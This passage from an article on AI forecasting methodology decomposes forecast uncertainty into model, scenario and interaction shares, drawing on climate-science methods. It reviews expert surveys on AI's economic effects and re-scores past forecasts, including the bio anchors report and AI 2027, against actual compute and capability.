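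Missing combinations are a particular risk in AI forecasting because small teams may run only the scenarios they find interesting. If nobody ran the strong-response model on the fast path, the average for the fast scenario in year 5 would fall from 9.36 doublings to 7.8. The simple formulas would then give an *S* of 1.40 instead of 3.11 and an *M* of 2.00 instead of 3.84. A regression that estimates the effects of models and scenarios together can correct most of this error, but running the missing combination is safer.

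### Where to count the interaction

The interaction's share in this example levels off just below 5%, which happens to be close to the level Yip and colleagues found for global temperature. Although the share is small, the crossover still depends on where analysts count it.

When the interaction has its own category, scenario uncertainty overtakes model uncertainty in year 6. Hawkins and Sutton's formula for model uncertainty includes the interaction, which delays the crossover until about year 6.5. Lehner and colleagues mention an alternative formula that calculates the variance across scenarios within each model and then averages over the models. This adds the interaction to scenario uncertainty instead, and the crossover comes in year 5.6.

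Measuring *M* only under the highest scenario, as Lehner and colleagues did, makes a much larger difference. By year 10, the fast path has 16.8 compute doublings, compared with an average of 12, so the same disagreement about *c* produces a larger spread in the outcome. *M* in year 10 is 30.1 instead of 15.4, and it exceeds *S* at every horizon. If *M* were measured only under the slow path, *S* would overtake it in year 4.

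Analysts can avoid assigning the interaction to either source by reporting two figures for each, a main effect that leaves out the interaction and a total effect that includes it. In year 10, the main effects are 39% for models and 56% for scenarios, and the total effects are 43% and 60%. When inputs are independent, their main effects add up to at most 100% and their total effects to at least 100%. A wide gap between an input's two figures means that its effect depends heavily on other inputs.

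### Changing the outcome

Forecasters often want to know when AI will reach a milestone. In this example, the date of the sixth doubling follows from the growth rate *g* after year 2:

*T* = 2 + (6/*c* − 2.4) / *g*

Without random variation, the dates range from 2.75 years, with a strong response and fast growth, to 10.5 years, with a weak response and slow growth. The average is 5.1 years, so year 5 is the natural point of comparison.

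The interaction's share rises from about 3% to 11% because a weak response causes a much longer delay when compute grows slowly. Compared with a medium response, a weak one delays the milestone by 1.4 years on the fast path and 4.2 years on the slow path.

The shares also depend on the milestone. Models contribute more than scenarios to the uncertainty about the sixth doubling, but scenarios account for 56% of the uncertainty about the twelfth and models for 36%. This is because more of the wait for the twelfth doubling comes after the compute paths have separated.

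The time horizon itself, in weeks of work, is another natural measure. The next table shows the results of four measures for the same nine combinations, again without random variation.

| Outcome | Model | Scenario | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings by year 5 | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| Date of the sixth doubling | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Time horizon in weeks, year 5 | 31% | 29% | 41% |
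| Whether the sixth doubling has happened by year 5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the time horizon is measured in weeks, the interaction becomes the largest source of uncertainty. With a strong response and fast growth, the horizon reaches about 5,700 weeks, or 114 working years, while the average over all nine combinations is about 840 weeks. That one combination accounts for 87% of the total variance. The shares for weeks therefore mostly reflect the most extreme combination, and a small change to its inputs could alter them greatly.

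*Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of how long groundwater remains underground, also noted that taking the logarithm of the outcome changes the variance shares, but it expected the same inputs to be important on both scales. That expectation was reasonable for groundwater, where the standard deviation was about half the mean. In the AI example, the standard deviation of the time horizon in weeks is twice the mean. Models still have a slightly larger main effect than scenarios, but the main effects leave out the largest part of the uncertainty.

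*Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* recommends measures of importance that stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes. Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sixth doubling will have happened by year 5. The answer is the same whether the outcome is measured in weeks or in doublings. Six of the nine combinations reach the sixth doubling in time, and the variance divides equally between models, scenarios and interaction. But this question discards a lot of information, because a combination that misses by a month counts the same as one that misses by five years.

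The number of doublings is the better choice for most purposes, because no single combination dominates it. The time horizon in weeks would suit someone whose gains or losses grow in proportion to task length. The date suits someone who has to prepare before a particular milestone.

Forecasters can also remove scenario uncertainty by reporting results at a given amount of compute instead of a given date. Lehner and colleagues did something similar for climate when they plotted global precipitation against global warming. At the same level of warming, disagreement about precipitation was barely greater among the CMIP6 models than among the CMIP5 models. In the AI example, differences between models account for 94% of the variance after six compute doublings, and random variation accounts for the rest. This clearly measures disagreement about the response to compute, but doesn't show when the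 six doublings will happen.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes shares like these should state:

- the outcome, its unit, and the date or milestone
- the compute scenarios, the date when they start to diverge, and the weight of each
- the response models, which of them share authors, data or code, and any missing combinations of model and scenario
- what random variation includes, especially whether it covers measurement error
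- where the interaction is counted, and which scenarios the analysts used to measure model uncertainty
- whether the compute path and the response are independent
- the total variance or the full range of outcomes, because a source's share can fall while its uncertainty grows
- how the shares change after removing the most extreme scenario, removing the most extreme model, or using another reasonable unit

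## What expert forecasts show about the sources of uncertainty

The shares in the worked example come from illustrative inputs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation with real forecasts of AI's effects on the US economy, rather than of AI capability. They asked people to forecast the economy under several scenarios of AI progress, then calculated how much of the variance came from differences between scenarios and how much from differences between forecasters.

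### The survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers had invited almost 4,900 experts, so those who took part are a small, self-selected group. To compensate, the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent to match those invited.

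Respondents first forecast economic growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. These forecasts were unconditional, meaning they took into account everything respondents believed about AI and the economy. Respondents then forecast the same outcomes under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability.

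| Scenario | Freelance software work AI can do | What robots can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half the jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as quickly as people | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelance engineer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

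The economists' median unconditional forecast was 2.5%. An ability counts in these scenarios only if the AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely companies use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

### The nested variance formula

To combine the forecasts, imagine picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and finally drawing a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for the scenario. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the result into four parts. Let *Y* be growth, *R* the scenario, *F* the forecaster, and *m*(*R*) the average growth across all forecasters in scenario *R*. E means an average, Var a variance, and the vertical bar "given". Then:

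Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *F*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *F*] | *R*)] + E[Var(*m*(*R*) | *F*)] + Var(E[*m*(*R*) | *F*])

In order, the four terms are:

- each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- disagreement between forecasters about average growth within a scenario
- each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are.

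The last two add up to the between-scenario variance. Karger and colleagues illustrate the formula with two invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Average growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A considers it four times as likely as B does, so A has four times the weight in the rapid scenario's average growth:

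0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%

In the other scenario A has a weight of 0.4 and B of 0.6, which gives an average of 2.24%. The between-scenario variance is therefore:

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

Within each scenario, forecasters are uncertain themselves and also disagree with each other. Their own uncertainty adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47, and their disagreement adds 0.19. Scenarios account for 89% of the total of 6.05, own uncertainty for 8% and disagreement for 3%.

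Of the 89%, 78 percentage points come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and 11 come from their disagreement about the probabilities. Even though A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, most of the between-scenario variance would remain if they agreed on the probabilities.

### Results for economists and AI experts

In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario accounts for 78.7% of the variance, and disagreement among forecasters within a scenario accounts for 16.1%. Differences between scenarios account for only 5.1%, including 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

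| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Growth to 2030, AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| Growth to 2050, economists | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| Growth to 2050, AI experts | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.7% |
| Participation in 2050, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.7% |
| Participation in 2050, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |
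| Participation in 2050, superforecasters | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.7% |

The between-scenario share is no higher than about 7% for any group or outcome in the study. The share from disagreement within a scenario varies much more, reaching 62% for AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. About 62% of American adults are now in the labour force. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected participation of 44% or less in 2050, and another quarter expected 61% or more.

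The slow and moderate scenarios account for 52 of the 62 percentage points of disagreement within scenarios among the AI experts. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two experts who both assume slow progress until then can still expect very different AI systems in 2050. The formula counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. The 62% may therefore include a good deal of disagreement about the pace of AI.

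### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Karger and colleagues use their results to challenge the economist Tom Cunningham, whom they quote as concluding that the disagreement among growth forecasts is "about the AI, not about the economics". *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compared 14 published forecasts, in which AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth.

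The published forecasts make very different assumptions about AI. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. The two highest, 30% from GATE and 18% from a model by Korinek and Suh, come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. In an earlier post, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham points out that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve.

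A rough calculation supports Cunningham's reading of these forecasts. It gives equal weight to four forecasts, two based on existing AI (Acemoglu's 0.07 points and Aghion and Bunel's figure of about 1 point) and two based on full automation. The difference between the two pairs accounts for 88% of the variance, almost the same as in the two-forecaster example. Economics still matters within the first pair. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's method with a different reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points, about ten times his figure.

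In the survey, by contrast, disagreement makes up 16.4% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts to 2030, and 98% of that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Economists who assigned an above-median probability to rapid progress predicted slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with everyone else's.

These results can both be correct because Cunningham explains why published forecasts differ, while Karger and colleagues explain the spread of opinion in a panel where extreme views are rare. A model's output can also differ from what its developers believe. For example, Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

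However, the survey does test one implication of Cunningham's claim. If people mostly agreed about the economics, economists told to assume rapid AI progress should forecast growth close to what the full-automation models project. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Under rapid progress, the median economist forecast growth of 3.3% for 2025–2029 and 3.5% for 2045–2049, while AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3%.

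Economists often explained their modest forecasts by saying that companies would adopt AI slowly. Cunningham classes the speed of adoption as an economic question, so this explanation counts against the claim that the dispute is mainly about AI. Cunningham's earlier post describes a similar pattern on Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy.

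The scenarios combine intellectual and physical abilities, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems, and the formula would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small. In written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics.

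### How the survey design affects the scenario share

With two scenarios, the between-scenario variance depends on the probability of rapid progress, *p*, and the gap in average growth between the scenarios, *d*:

between-scenario variance = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²

The published variances for economists' growth forecasts to 2030 imply that *p* is about 13% and *d* about 1 percentage point. Each rough estimate below changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

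| Change | Between-scenario share |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Rapid progress has a 20% probability | 7% |
| Rapid progress has a 50% probability | 8% |
| Slow and moderate progress are separate scenarios | 9% |
| The gap in average growth is 3 points | 32% |

The share is therefore small mainly because economists expected rapid progress to add so little to growth, and the low probability of rapid progress explains little of the result. Even if some economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen, with the same average probability and the same gap in expected growth, disagreement about the pace of AI would account for only about 5% of the variance.

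Several features of the survey could make the gap between scenarios too small. The 2030 growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. AI that became this capable late in the period would have almost no time to affect growth. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the between-scenario share for growth to 2050 is also about 5%.

Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they combined the distributions, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. Some AI experts forecast growth well above the cap. A forecast of 30% growth would count as 10%, and forecasts like that account for most of the range in Cunningham's comparison. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

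The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Merging them hides much of the disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for rapid progress. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so separating them would add just three or four points to the between-scenario share.

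Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each person's growth percentiles. A normal curve is symmetrical, so it cannot represent the beliefs of a forecaster who expects ordinary growth but sees a small chance of an enormous acceleration. They then calculated what each person's unconditional and rapid forecasts implied about the merged scenario.

Some answers implied a negative variance for the merged scenario, which is impossible. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 20% probability, with a standard deviation for growth of 3 points in that scenario and 1 point overall. The rapid scenario alone would then contribute 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 to the variance, more than the total of 1. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers. They report in the main text that this removed 11 to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, but the range in the appendix is about 6 to 16%. For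 AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, the appendix figure is 24%.

The dropped answers are probably not typical, because people who consider rapid progress likely and its effects very uncertain are more likely to fail this test. Removing their answers therefore tends to lower the scenario share, which may be why the implied probability of rapid progress is 13%, slightly below the 14% average for all economists.

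### The February 2026 comparison

A second panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The February survey included 231 experts. Economists made up 23% of them, compared with 57% of the original expert sample.

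| Median forecast | Original survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress, economists | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of rapid progress, AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Probability of rapid progress, superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Growth to 2030, economists | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030 with rapid progress, economists | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth to 2030 with rapid progress, all experts | 3.5% | 4.0% |

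LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, but they gave the same unconditional growth forecast. This fits the original result, because if rapid progress adds about 1 percentage point to growth, raising its probability by 10 percentage points should raise expected growth by only 0.1 percentage points. LEAP's computer scientists gave a higher median growth forecast under rapid progress, at 5%.

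The probabilities may be higher because opinions changed after the original survey, which began four months earlier, or because the two panels included different people. Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of forecasts but do not repeat the variance calculation for LEAP. By the rough estimate above, a 20% probability would raise the between-scenario share for economists from 5% to about 7%.

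### Why these are not the climate components

The survey's shares measure different things from the climate components, though they look similar. A forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario is broader than internal variability, because the forecaster can also be unsure which model of the economy is right.

Suppose AI will produce growth of either 2% or 4%, depending on how easily it can replace workers. If two forecasters each consider both results equally likely, the variance of their combined forecast is 1, and all of it comes from each forecaster's uncertainty. If one is certain of 2% and the other of 4%, the variance is still 1, but all of it comes from their disagreement. A climate-style calculation would count this variance as model uncertainty in both cases.

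The 78.7% therefore combines uncertainty about random events, such as recessions, with uncertainty about how AI affects the economy, and the survey doesn't separate the two. If all disagreement within a scenario counts as model uncertainty, model uncertainty could make up anywhere from 16 to 95% of the uncertainty in economists' growth forecasts to 2030. Disagreement within a scenario also includes the interaction, because forecasters differ in how much they expect rapid progress to change growth.

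The between-scenario share also differs from the one in climate projections. The survey uses outcome scenarios, which specify AI capability rather than compute. Two respondents who expect the same investment in compute can disagree about whether it will produce rapid progress. In a compute-based calculation, this disagreement would be model uncertainty, but in the survey it affects the probabilities of the scenarios. Climate scenarios usually have no probabilities, so disagreement about scenario probabilities has no counterpart in the standard climate method.

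A small scenario share for growth is also weak evidence about the scenario share for capability. Growth depends on AI, but also on population, trade, politics and the business cycle, which add variance unrelated to the scenarios. In the worked example, compute scenarios account for 42% of the variance in capability in year 5. If capability explains 5% of the variance in growth, compute scenarios would explain only about 2% of it (0.42 × 0.05), assuming linear relationships and that compute affects growth only through capability. They would also explain 2% if they accounted for 20% of the variance in capability and capability explained 10% of the variance in growth.

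## Checking a conditional forecast against events

A conditional forecast can miss because the inputs did not follow the scenario, or because the response model was wrong about what those inputs would produce. Comparing the forecast with the outcome does not show which error occurred. The two errors can also cancel, making the forecast look accurate when both parts were wrong. Separating them requires two checks. An input check compares actual compute with the assumed path. A response check compares the outcome with the model's prediction for the compute companies actually used.

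### How climate scientists re-score old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, made both checks on 17 projections of global temperature from 1970 to 2001. The input was radiative forcing, the extra heat the planet absorbs. Eight of the 17 had assumed forcing that grew clearly faster or slower than it really did, so the researchers also calculated how much warming went with each unit of forcing:

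implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity. A doubling of CO₂ adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is in degrees per doubling. A model with the right physics should do well on this measure even if it assumed the wrong emissions.

A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, while four overestimated warming and three underestimated it. On warming per unit of forcing, 14 were consistent.

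The best-known case is climatologist James Hansen's 1988 projection, which had three scenarios and featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. In the skill scores below, 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is one that does no better than predicting no change.

| Hansen's scenario | Assumed growth in forcing | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high emissions) | 97% faster than observed | 0.38 | 0.81 |
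| B ("most plausible") | 27% faster than observed | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C (drastic cuts) | Almost none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to allow for the forcing gives 1.21, so the model's response was about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

The method fails for Scenario C, in which forcing levels off. Oceans take decades to warm, so temperature keeps rising for years after forcing stops growing. Dividing that warming by the small change in forcing gives a response that is much too high. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, the correction works well only when forcing grows almost linearly.

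The correction did not raise the average skill score, which is 0.69 on both measures. Several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing instantly, which made their response too strong, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made their forcing too weak. One from 1970 scores 0.91 on temperature and only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. Wider error margins may also account for part of the rise from 10 consistent projections to 14, because past forcing is harder to measure than past temperature.

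### Cotra's assumptions and what followed

Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. It then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate when developers could afford that much compute. In the model, the chance that they could do so by 2050 was about 46%. Spending and chip prices form the compute path, while algorithmic progress and the compute requirement are part of the response.

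Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's forecast was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Without the algorithmic progress, compute alone grew about 3.6-fold a year, against an assumed 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about a quarter of the error and algorithms for about three-quarters. Over five years, the combined error compounds to a factor of more than 200.

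Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper on image recognition and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament answered questions about some of the same inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's. The last column below adds later estimates, all from Epoch AI.

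| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years |

Cotra's figure for operations per dollar dates from 2022, when she raised her original estimate roughly tenfold to account for better chips, bulk discounts and more efficient use. The superforecasters' question on chips asked for retail prices, which explains much of the gap between their figure and Cotra's. Cotra's estimate of training cost was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of 11. According to Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, OpenAI had already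 spent about $50 million on GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition, where progress is easier than in AI generally.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. The biggest reason is that they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

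With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly, so they disagreed about more than the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, arguing for earlier dates, objected that the compute requirement matters far more than anything the tournament covered. Changing only that requirement to a value he considered reasonable moved the median to about 2030. No one can check the requirement until someone builds transformative AI, so Cotra's response model has been only partly tested.

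The published range of dates also left out uncertainty about spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that each of these had a single assumed path, while the compute requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. The forecast was therefore conditional on those paths, although many readers thought its range covered all the uncertainty.

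*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) came close to a proper response check by putting newer data into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do moved it to 2032 alone, and to late 2028 when combined with the first change. Because Crox updated compute and algorithms in one step, the five- or six-year shift from the first change is not purely an input error.

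### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains dated, numerical predictions for compute and capability. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. A pace of 50% would mean that AI had made half the predicted progress in the time available.

Compute explains little of the shortfall. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it "mostly on pace". In their footnotes, averaging the categories gives a pace of 58 to 66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions raises it to 75%, because seven of them concerned compute. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight must have averaged about 53%.

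The possible exception is the largest training run. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the scenario had the leading company training a model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 and preparing for 10²⁸. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had yet trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. If they are right, a response check based on the largest run would give a better result than one based on total compute, because AI systems improved a good deal without bigger runs. The forecaster has to choose the compute measure in advance, because choosing it afterward could determine the result of the check.

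Some of the gap had causes other than compute and the response to it. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected curve. AI's effect on research speed grew at only 17% of the scenario's pace. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The rate of increase was similar to what they had expected, but from a lower starting point.

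Actual AI capability lagged behind the scenario in some areas. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year compared with a forecast of $18 billion.

The scores from different dates are not strictly comparable. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%, but they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation. A rising score can therefore reflect both faster progress and a change in the questions. By November, METR's findings implied that AI's speed-up of research was ahead of the scenario.

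### Which forecasters were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What these leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

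| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
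| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other forecasters'. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

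The pattern was less clear in 2025. Respondents to the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Cotra's predictions for the same year, discussed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

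Todd's own explanations mostly concern the response. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Finally, Todd treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as more like one from 10% to 12%, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it represents the same advance as one from 10% to 20%.

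The growth of compute supports the same conclusion. New computing capacity has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023, so an unexpected surge cannot easily explain the surprise. But some forecasters may have expected a much sharper slowdown. If superforecasters in 2025 still held views on spending like those of the 2022 tournament, they misjudged the inputs as well. A forecast of "32% by the end of 2026" includes no projection of compute growth, so nobody can check afterwards whether the forecasters misjudged it.

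Input errors are even harder to distinguish from response errors because revenue affects investment. A forecaster who expects weak AI systems will also expect low revenue and therefore little compute, so the response error causes the input error.

### A procedure for re-scoring

Forecasters can avoid most of these difficulties by preparing for the check when they publish:

1. Record the assumed compute path year by year, stating whose compute it covers and how much goes to training and experiments.
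2. Publish the response rule as a formula or as code, with its parameters fixed.
3. When the date arrives, run the same rule with actual compute.
4. Compare the rerun with the outcome, and score the remaining error against the random variation and measurement error expected in advance.

The 2025 model of Whitfill and colleagues allows a rough test. METR's later estimate, based on its expanded task set, gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 3.6 hours. Fifteen months later, the best models reached about 40 hours. With a 7-month doubling time and a ratio of 1 between time horizon growth and compute growth, the model assumes that R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year. This test applies the earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2026, 3.9-fold, to the whole period.

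| | Doublings in 15 months | Time horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2.14 | 16 hours |
| Rerun with actual compute | 2.45 | 20 hours |
| Measured | 3.47 | 40 hours |

The forecast fell short by 1.33 doublings. Faster compute growth explains 0.31 of them, or 23%. Apart from noise, the remaining 1.02 are the error in the response. The split resembles the one for Cotra's report, though two rough calculations are too few to suggest a rule.

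The result is sensitive to the compute estimate. If R&D compute had actually grown fivefold a year, the rerun would give 2.9 doublings, and compute would explain 57% of the shortfall. Hausfather and colleagues dealt with the same problem by combining 1,000 estimates of past forcing with five temperature records. AI forecasters could rerun their models over a range of compute estimates and report how compute's share of the shortfall changes.

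The remaining error is also uncertain. METR's choice of tasks alone can shift a time horizon by one doubling, which is about the size of the remaining error. Part of that shift affects both measurements equally and cancels, but this single comparison would still not be enough to reject the model.

A forecast's score also depends on the baseline it is compared with. The original forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5, yet it has a skill score of 0.62 against a prediction of no change, because that baseline is too easy to beat in a field that grows this fast. A better test for a response model is whether its rerun comes closer to the outcome than an extension of the previous trend does.

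### When a forecast cannot be scored

If forecasters don't state the compute path they assumed, they or their critics have to reconstruct it later, when everyone knows the outcome and can choose assumptions that suit their case. Unstated policy assumptions cause the same problem. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI, and its members had made different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues now state that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Readers now know how to treat a delay caused by regulation, but the statement doesn't give them a compute path to compare with events.

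Saturated benchmarks hide errors in forecasts. FrontierMath had only six percentage points left to gain in September 2026, so two forecasting models that disagree widely about later progress can both predict a score close to 100% and both be right. METR's current tasks limit the time horizon measure in a similar way, which is another reason to treat the 40-hour figure above with caution. Forecasters can use an index that combines many benchmarks and adds harder ones over time, or publish predictions for several outcomes so that at least one remains informative.

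Most scenarios never occur. If no company adopts the 15% cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose, nobody can score their estimate that it would cause a delay of about a year. Rerunning their model with actual compute would still test it, but only under rapid compute growth. Hansen's Scenario C also shows why forecasters should rerun the whole model instead of dividing the outcome by the input. If R&D compute stopped growing but AI systems improved for another year using ideas from earlier experiments, the ratio of progress to compute growth would be infinite, even if the model had predicted that year correctly.

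Forecasters can still check parts of a scenario. In the four illustrative paths to 2031, the policy-cap path matches the continued-growth path until the end of 2028, so its forecast up to then can be scored whether or not a cap follows. Forecasters can also test a response model without waiting for the whole industry to slow down. If two developers' R&D compute grows at different rates, the model should predict which of them improves faster.
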